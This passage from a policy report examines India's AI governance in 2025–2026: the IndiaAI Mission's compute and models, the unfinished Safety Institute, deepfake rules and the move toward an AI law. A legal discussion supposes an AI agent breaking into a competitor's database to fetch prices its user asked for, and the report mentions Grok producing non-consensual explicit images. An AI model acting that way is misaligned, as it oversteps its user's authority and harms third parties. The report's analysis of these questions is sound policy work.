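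The table tracks the size of the pool. The January 2025 figure comes from IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), and the October 2026 proposal comes from Aryan's *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (2026).

| Date | GPUs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 10,000 | Original goal |
| January 2025 | More than 18,000 | Offered by approved companies |
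| August 2025 | 38,231 | In the pool |
| February 2026 | More than 38,000 | In the pool, with a target of 100,000 |
| October 2026 | 10,000 | Proposed addition |

The Mission passed its original GPU goal within a year and nearly quadrupled it by August 2025, but the pool then stopped growing. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* reports that the government is adding 20,000 GPUs. Even if the 10,000 proposed in October are in addition to those, the total will be about a third short of the target.

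It is also unclear how heavily the existing pool is used. By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects and 9.318 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is enough to run 38,000 GPUs for about ten days. The figure may leave out the large allocations to model developers, so it does not prove that the GPUs are idle. But low demand would help explain why the government offered in October to guarantee the use of GPUs for up to five years. It would also fit Business Standard's report, *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

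#### Hardware or data

Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, objected to the emphasis on hardware. He cited an estimate by Bharath Reddy of Takshashila that computing power takes over 40% of the Mission's allocation. Sahdev argued that the price of computing power falls every year without India's help, and that a GPU is close to scrap within about eight years. He saw India's real advantage in its languages, since the constitution lists 22 and hundreds more are in use.

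Sahdev's argument about price is strong, but it overlooks access. Prasada, the minister of state, told Parliament that GPUs come mainly from one country, according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026). A supplier or its government could refuse to sell them at any price. Cheaper chips in 2030 also won't help a start-up that wants to train a model this year. But Sahdev's priorities look right for safety testing, because cheaper chips do not produce test material such as medical questions in Tamil with reliable answers.

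The other pillars have moved more slowly, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When India's AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality* also found. In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau wrote that FutureSkills was supporting 13,500 students, from undergraduates to doctoral researchers. According to ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026), Prasada told Parliament in July that the programme had awarded 686 fellowships, which is about 5% of the February figure.

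### The models India has paid for

By August 2026 the government had chosen 20 proposals for foundation models. Twelve are for large models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images, and eight are for small language models. The developers keep the intellectual property. The government covers up to 25% of their computing costs, giving 40% of this support as a grant and 60% in return for equity. The largest award, 988 crore rupees ($112 million), went to BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India's Big AI Build* reports.

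Under the equity terms, the government may take 1–2% of Sarvam AI through convertible instruments, which turn into shares later, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. The stake would be worth $15–30 million at the company's $1.5 billion valuation. Taxpayers would share in any success, but the government would part-own a company it also regulates. A stake this small would give officials no control and only a slight reason to go easy on Sarvam. The conflict of interest would grow if the government took similar stakes in most of the developers it funds.

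Most of the funded models are for Indian languages, particular industries or cheap devices. Sarvam has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Gnani.AI has released a speech-to-speech model, and Avataar AI has released a video generator. Construction World reports that some of the Indian models beat frontier models on regional benchmarks, especially at understanding documents.

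Three more developers released models in November 2026. Soket's EKA-1 works in all 22 listed languages and English, and ZenteiQ's two Dhīr models are small enough to run on a phone without an internet connection, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026). The third developer, Chariot, worked on how language models split text into fragments called tokens. Many models split Indian scripts into far more tokens than English, which makes each sentence slower and more expensive to process. Chariot's method maps 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto 350 shared letters, so a model can apply what it learns in one language to another. On Indian text it needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's method. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that, with the same computing power, performance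 rose by 5–8% in Indian languages and did not fall in English.

These models do not compete with the most capable American and Chinese systems overall, and the government no longer presents that as its aim. Officials once spoke of an Indian equivalent to the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI breakthrough. By September 2026, ministry sources were describing a focus on applications that serve people, according to Rediff's *India Prioritises People-Centric AI Amidst Global Pause Calls* (2026). They gave this focus as the reason India would not join calls to slow AI down, which concerned frontier models.

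That distinction offers limited reassurance because Indians also use foreign frontier models. The Mission has shown that Indian teams can train useful models cheaply, and engineers who train models learn some of what a tester needs to know. But the results announced so far concern cost, speed and language coverage, and do not show that anyone in India can find dangerous behaviour in a model much more capable than their own.

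### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

In December 2024 Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of Parliament, asked whether the planned AI safety institute would advise rather than regulate. MeitY's reply, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), described each of the Mission's pillars and mentioned a consultation on the institute's design, but did not answer his question. Vaishnaw announced the institute in January 2025.

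IndiaAI lists the Safety Institute's functions as research on tools and benchmarks, frameworks suited to India, training, and preparation for the next generation of AI. The Guidelines' committee also wanted the institute to draft standards, work with foreign counterparts and advise regulators. None of these functions would let it demand access to a model, fine a company or stop a release.

The institute has a hub-and-spoke design, in which a central office allocates work to partner organisations that each set up their own "cell". In May 2025, IndiaAI invited universities, companies, start-ups and public bodies to apply, and it later extended the deadline to 9 July. The design lets the government draw on experts where they already work instead of recruiting a large staff in Delhi. It suits long research projects better than urgently assessing a new model, which requires a permanent team with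 secure access. Since AI companies can become partners, the institute would also need rules to stop developers from shaping the tests for their own products.

Officials have described the institute's status inconsistently. In its call for partners, IndiaAI wrote that the institute "has been established". In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau wrote that India "is establishing" it, and Prasada told Parliament much the same in July. In October, 20 months after the institute was announced, the Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, still described its "formal constitution" as a future step, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). The headline of a Hindustan Times opinion article a few days earlier also indicated that India still lacked an institute: *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). None of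 the official statements gives a budget, a number of staff or a list of partners.

The Mission funds safety research. It chose eight projects in 2024 and had 13 by February 2026, the same number Shrivastava gave in October. IIT Jodhpur is working on machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model. The National Institute of Technology in Raipur is studying bias in healthcare systems, and Civic Data Labs is building an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms. The original eight projects mostly concern fairness, privacy and explanation. These matter to a welfare office or a hospital, but judging by their titles, none of the eight measures whether a model can carry out cyberattacks or evade human control.

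Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said at the same conference as Shrivastava that India had "not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark". Developing benchmarks is part of the Safety Institute's mandate. His criticism carries extra weight because his university holds one of the Mission's safety grants.

### Could India assess a frontier model?

Assessing a frontier model takes computing power, suitable tests, staff who know how to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, and access to the model itself. India has the computing power, but access has been harder to get. Developers of closed models usually run them on their own machines, so more GPUs in India would do little to help an outside tester.

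The government spent months seeking Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. In July 2026 Krishnan, the ministry's Secretary, said officials were negotiating with the company and the United States government, and that American export restrictions were a hurdle. Meanwhile CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity response team, rehearsed by using other models in an isolated environment to look for and fix flaws in software code. IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) puts these models at 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities.

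CERT-In had access to Claude Mythos by early November, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. Ministry sources said it would proceed slowly to avoid causing more harm than it prevented. The agency planned to begin by studying the model's capabilities and risks, which is a limited form of assessment. However, the main purpose of the access is to find weaknesses in software. A safety evaluation would instead test, for example, how much Mythos could help an attacker and whether it stays within its instructions.

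The Indian body with access to a frontier model is a cybersecurity agency, and its access depends on the consent of a foreign company and probably of a foreign government. The Safety Institute has given no public sign that it could test such a model. It could start with open-weight models, which its partners could download and run on the Mission's GPUs without asking a developer's permission. They could test these models in Indian languages that foreign laboratories may neglect. The case for building capacity first is strongest for this kind of testing, and the lack of an Indian benchmark is hardest to excuse here.

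### The AI Impact Summit

The government took its argument about capacity to the AI Impact Summit, which it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit series began with Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the Delhi summit was the first held in the Global South, a loose term for the world's poorer countries.

India organised the AI Impact Summit around three themes. "People" covered rights, public services and a fair share of AI's benefits, "planet" covered energy use and climate, and "progress" covered growth and innovation. Seven working groups dealt with skills, social inclusion, safe and trusted AI, science, resilience and efficiency, access to AI resources, and economic development. More than 100 countries took part in the groups, according to the Press Information Bureau.

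The summit's declaration, like those of earlier summits, was a political statement that created no legal duties. The company commitments that the government publicised beforehand were investments, with Microsoft, Amazon and Google planning to spend a combined 5.65 trillion rupees (more than $60 billion), mainly on data centres and cloud services in India. These plans may add to India's computing power, but they do not oblige the companies to test their models or share the results.

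India made a more specific commitment on the fifth day, when it joined Pax Silica, a coalition for cooperation with the United States on strategic technology and supply chains. NeGD, a government digital agency, announced the move. Membership did not settle India's access to frontier models, and five months later Krishnan was still describing American export restrictions as an obstacle.

Singh, the minister who spoke in Geneva, presented the summit as a contribution to safe AI and said it had reflected the principles of human oversight, human rights and preventing misuse. The wider agenda also made practical sense. A country that cannot afford processors or find data in its own languages has little use for a summit devoted to the risks of models it cannot examine. Many people in India face a more immediate danger from a welfare system that misunderstands their language than from an AI system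 that escapes control.

But the change of agenda left less room for safety. Safety, which gave the Bletchley summit its name, was the subject of one of the seven working groups in Delhi. The official description of that group mentions transparency, accountability and shared safeguards, but not dangerous capabilities or loss of control, although the Guidelines' committee had warned about both three months earlier. A summit can cover more topics without neglecting safety, but the broader agenda is harder to defend when the host's own safety institute is unfinished.

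The summit did not secure India a place in the most important talks on those risks either. In late September 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI safety and incidents, with more discussions planned for November. Shrivastava responded that India and other countries had to be part of any consultation on the rules, according to Business Standard.

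## Binding rules and the 2026 move towards an AI law

On 19 December 2025, six weeks after releasing the Guidelines, the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that India did not yet need a single AI law for all sectors. It expected the IT Act, data protection law and sectoral regulators to deal with many of the risks, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). Over the next ten months, the ministry used its existing powers to place new duties on platforms, and the limits of those powers became clearer. By the end of that period, the minister wanted a law.

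### The February 2026 rules on synthetic content

The December position soon came under pressure. Around the New Year, many explicit images of people who had not consented to them appeared on X, and users attributed the images to Grok, the platform's chatbot. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Controversy over Grok's images*, the ministry sent X a notice on 2 January 2026 accusing it of failing to meet its due-diligence duties.

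The ministry published a draft of stricter rules in October 2025, according to Khaitan & Co's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026*, and notified the final version on 10 February 2026 as an amendment to the IT Rules. Platforms had ten days to prepare before it took effect. The ministry made the amendment under section 87 of the IT Act, as Chambers' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) notes, so it is binding law, unlike an advisory.

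The amendment covers "synthetically generated information". Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* quotes the definition, which includes audio, images and video created or altered by computer so that they seem real. The material must also depict a person or event in a way that people would probably mistake for a real one. The definition would cover a cloned voice asking a relative for money but not an obvious cartoon of a politician.

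The definition does not cover AI-generated text. The chatbot answer about Modi that angered the government in 2024 was text, so the same answer today would not need a label under these rules.

The duties apply to intermediaries of every kind, including social networks and gaming services, according to SCC Online's *IT Rules 2026 AI and intermediary compliance* (2026). They must remind users of the rules at least once every three months, label synthetic content and attach traceable metadata to it. Outlook India's *Generative AI safe harbour status dependent on function* summarises a July reply to Parliament in which the government added that intermediaries must use automated tools or other technical means to stop people making or spreading unlawful synthetic content.

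The ministry also shortened the time platforms have to respond to orders and complaints. The figures below come from its FAQ, *IT Act & Rules*.

| What the platform receives | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A court or government order to remove content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual content or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Other complaints seeking removal of prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |

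The two-hour deadline is easy to defend, because intimate images spread quickly and removing them the next day does little for the victim. The three-hour deadline is harder to justify, because it applies to government orders about ordinary posts as well as deepfakes and leaves platforms almost no time to check whether an order is lawful. Most platforms will remove a post rather than wait, since waiting puts their safe harbour at risk and removing a lawful post carries very little risk.

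The drafting also shows signs of haste. On 26 February the ministry corrected a passage that cited the code of criminal procedure instead of the criminal code (The Gazette of India, *Corrigenda*, 2026).

### How far the ministry can stretch the IT Act

The ministry then proposed a second amendment, which would make obeying its advisories a condition of safe harbour. It took comments on the draft until 7 May. According to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), the draft would require each advisory to be in writing, state its legal basis and specify which intermediaries it covered. The permission clause of March 2024 would have had trouble meeting the requirement to state a legal basis. But a platform that doubted an advisory's stated legal basis would have to go to court and risk its safe harbour in the meantime. Critics writing on Mondaq also warned that the draft's broad wording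 would lead users to keep quiet when they were unsure whether the law applied to them.

A dispute with WhatsApp showed how much the ministry could ask for even without this amendment. On 29 June WhatsApp announced that users would be able to adopt usernames. The ministry feared that criminals would use them to impersonate people. It gave the company three days to explain why the feature should not attract action under section 79 and asked it to delay the Indian launch until a consultation was over. Telegram and Signal soon received similar notices, according to Nadkarni (2026) in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column by an executive at the software company Persistent Systems. As Nadkarni wrote a month after the dispute, it led people to ask whether the ministry was using safe harbour to approve products before launch. Critics had made a similar complaint about the March 2024 advisory.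 The WhatsApp case did not involve AI, but the ministry could send the same kind of notice about a chatbot on a social network.

### AIGEG and its expert committee

On 13 April 2026 the ministry set up the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) to coordinate policy across government. It did so through an office memorandum, an internal government order, so the group has no statutory powers. MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026) lists ten members. The electronics and IT minister chairs the group, the minister of state is deputy chair, and the ministry's Secretary is convener. The others are the Principal Scientific Adviser, the Chief Economic Adviser, the head of NITI Aayog, the secretaries for telecommunications, economic affairs, and science and technology, and a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat.

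The Guidelines' committee had proposed a similar body, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser and including sectoral regulators. In AIGEG the adviser is an ordinary member, and the memorandum lists no regulators. A cabinet minister in the chair has more power to settle disputes between departments, but this minister also runs the IndiaAI Mission's funding. An adviser without a spending programme would have been better placed to question whether AI was ready for a particular use. Leaving out the regulators AIGEG is supposed to coordinate is odder still, because the policy of relying on existing law depends mostly on the Reserve Bank and its counterparts to apply that law.

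The biggest addition is the work on jobs. AIGEG must draw up a ten-year plan for AI deployment that considers which jobs AI will affect and where job losses will be concentrated. It must also sort uses of AI into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", depending on the available data and skills, the legal framework and how well workers could adjust. For example, the group could recommend deferring software that works if it could replace thousands of call-centre workers in a city with few other jobs. This is more cautious than the Guidelines' preference for innovation over restraint. Yet the labour ministry has no seat on the group, and neither does the law ministry, although AIGEG must also study whether laws need amending.

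A Technology and Policy Expert Committee is meant to advise the group on new technologies, risks and regulation, but the memorandum does not set it up or name any members. In May, Khaitan & Co (2026) still described the committee as something the government envisioned.

AIGEG has no publicly reported decisions so far. It has many suggestions to sort through. Krishnan said in July that ministries had sent in about 762 for using AI. He and Vaishnaw, not the group, have made the announcements about a new law.

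### From June to December 2026

Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology had called for legislation before ministers did. In *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report presented on 30 March, the committee urged the government to explore a comprehensive law against the misuse of AI. It also hoped that Parliament would soon pass the Digital India Act, which officials said they were still formulating.

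Vaishnaw's change of position became public on 11 June, four months before the speech that attracted the most attention. He told the Press Trust of India that the country needed a new law because the "world of AI is very different" from the one in which Parliament passed the IT Act in 2000. Nadkarni thought the government might put the AI provisions into its long-planned replacement for that Act instead of passing a separate AI law.

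Krishnan explained further on 3 July, at a cybersecurity event in Delhi. He said that existing law had been enough for early problems such as deepfakes because the ministry could make new rules under it, but that newer threats might need more and "we may need to make a new law". Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, also quotes him as saying that he and the minister had always promised to look at regulation when the time was right, and "it appears that the time is getting right". On 9 July he said that the government would consult different groups and begin drafting.

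Vaishnaw did not say in October why he had changed his mind. Cybersecurity is the most likely reason, given where Krishnan spoke and what else was happening. In early June the Reserve Bank had told banks to assess their exposure to attacks using frontier AI, and in July Krishnan was seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos despite American export restrictions. An Indian law could set conditions for models that companies offer in India, but it would not remove those restrictions and could not make a foreign company supply a model.

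On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. He said it would focus on safety and also cover deepfakes and skills. According to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), he did not think legislation alone could govern AI and wanted a "techno-legal solution", with industry taking the main responsibility for tackling the risks. Much of this is similar to the Guidelines.

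He was firmer about legislation on 23 October, when he said at the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi that the risks of AI now warranted a law and additional regulation. He wanted human oversight of all AI systems and called on the leading AI countries to agree on principles for evaluating them. But he did not describe any obligations the law might contain, and he now promised the paper only in the "coming weeks".

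By 6 December the paper was four weeks late. Hindustan Times reported that the ministry blamed developments in advanced AI models, at a time of global concern about AI and encryption. This is a reasonable excuse for a short delay, because officials would not want to publish safety questions that new discoveries had already made outdated, but not for a long one, since the models will keep changing. A consultation paper commits the government to very little. Public comments, a draft bill and a vote in Parliament would still have to follow, and the ministry has not got that far with the Digital India Act, which it has been working on since 2022.

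### The arguments for and against a statute

The Standing Committee argued for a new law because several countries have passed binding laws against the misuse of AI and because innocent people, "especially women and children", need protection from fraud, intimidation and deepfakes. Most of these acts are already crimes in India, so the argument does not show that a new law is necessary.

The evidence the committee collected contains a better argument. The agriculture ministry told it that farmers hesitate to use AI partly because nobody knows who is liable if a system recommends the wrong dose of fertiliser and the crop fails. Even though no criminal, deepfake or unlawful post is involved, the farmer needs a rule that divides responsibility among the developer of the model, the company that built the advice service and the public body that promoted it. A statute that set out graded liability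 could provide one.

The lack of such rules has come up in court. In a case brought by the online marketplace IndiaMART against OpenAI, Justice Kapur of the Calcutta High Court called the legal status of AI "complicated and vexed". *Denying Safe Harbor*, a commentary by the law firm Prime Legal, takes the judge to mean that a full answer will require legislation.

Industry's main objection to a broad AI law is that compliance costs favour large companies, an argument start-up founders also made against the permission requirement in 2024. This objection is strongest against licensing. It has much less force against a law that sets out who must compensate a farmer, since small companies also suffer when they cannot predict their liability. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024) examined views across government, industry and civil society, starting with whether India needed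 new AI rules at all.

Industry can also point out that existing law is adapting. In June the Reserve Bank published draft guidance that would require banks to manage the risks of AI models they buy from others. On 24 July the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI an interim order against OpenAI, finding at this early stage that the fair-dealing exception in copyright law covered the storage of ANI's work for training. The Guidelines' committee had wanted a new exception for this. Courts have also repeatedly ordered deepfakes removed. In April IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) described judges as increasingly comfortable using existing law against AI harms.

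This record is strong evidence that AI in India is already subject to some legal constraints. But courts decide one dispute at a time, usually after the harm has occurred, and the Reserve Bank's rules bind only the financial companies it supervises. The government relied on data protection law in its December statement, but that law does not take full effect until 13 May 2027.

### Whether existing law reaches general-purpose models

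The IndiaMART case exposed uncertainty about how the IT Act classifies ChatGPT. IndiaMART wanted ChatGPT to give its business more prominence, and the court found that OpenAI had no duty to promote it. The court also reasoned that a search engine, like a directory, points users to other people's websites, whereas ChatGPT produces its own answers. JSA (2026) reports the court's preliminary view that ChatGPT is probably an "originator", the Act's term for whoever creates or sends a message, and not an intermediary. A full trial could still lead to a different conclusion.

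As an originator, OpenAI would get no safe harbour. But the IT Rules place their due-diligence duties on intermediaries, so a chatbot company that is only an originator might escape the ministry's duties on labels and takedowns. A victim would then have to find some other law that the company had broken. The government's position is that a service's classification depends on its functions. That may be right, and one company could be an intermediary for some functions and an originator for others, but a developer would still be unsure which duties apply until a court had looked at its product.

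The Grok affair was simpler because the chatbot was part of a social network. The ministry could write to X about its duties as a platform without deciding Grok's legal status. xAI, Grok's developer, called the chatbot a neutral tool and said users were responsible. Lawyers writing on Mondaq replied that the developer's choices about training data and safeguards also shape what a chatbot produces. The ministry would find it harder to act against a developer that only makes the model and leaves other companies to distribute the images.

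The law is even less clear about agents, which are AI systems that take actions for their users. Suppose an exporter asks an agent for a competitor's prices, and the agent breaks into the competitor's database to get them. The home ministry told the Standing Committee that the IT Act punishes unauthorised access, including access gained with AI tools. But section 66 requires a person to have acted dishonestly or fraudulently. The exporter only asked for prices, and the agent's developer may never have heard of either company. The competitor could seek compensation, but would first have to get a ruling on whose act it was.

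Existing law works well when a person uses AI to do something already illegal, or when a regulated company such as a bank uses a model, but it works badly when a model behaves in a way that neither its user nor its developer intended. Targeted amendments to the IT Act could close part of this gap, as the Guidelines' committee suggested. A duty to test powerful models before release would need a new legal basis.

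### Whether firms comply without compulsion

The ministry asked companies to label synthetic content in March 2024 and made labels compulsory less than two years later. The change shows that the ministry no longer thought a request was enough, though it published no count of how many companies had complied. Companies that signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the February 2026 summit promised to be more open about how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in more languages. These promises are also voluntary, and it is too early to say whether the companies will keep them.

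Binding rules have had mixed results. In August, six months after the new deadlines took effect, the Bombay High Court had to order platforms to remove deepfakes that falsely linked the minister Nitin Gadkari and his family to wrongdoing. The judges asked why platforms had no effective process for dealing with clearly abusive material before victims went to court. In a more serious failure, investigators found paid advertisements involving child sexual abuse on Meta's services, and the ministry sent the company a notice. Researchers later reported that AI-generated advertisements of this kind were still appearing. Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta executive, expressed the company's regret to Vaishnaw.

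These cases weaken the argument for relying on voluntary measures, because companies that fall short of legal duties are unlikely to do better with optional ones. They are also a reason not to expect too much from a statute, since Meta already had a duty to keep such material off its services and the problem in its case was enforcement.

A law that required safety tests would be harder still to enforce, because officials would need people able to check the results. According to the Standing Committee's report, the IndiaAI Mission set aside 20.46 crore rupees for its safety pillar, about 0.2% of its budget. Rules would also be difficult to enforce against some foreign companies. India has a registration system for virtual private networks, services that hide a user's location and traffic, but Krishnan acknowledged in July that many providers serve Indian users from abroad without registering.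 Meta has too much business in India to do that, but a small foreign developer could ignore Indian rules while Indians downloaded its model for free.
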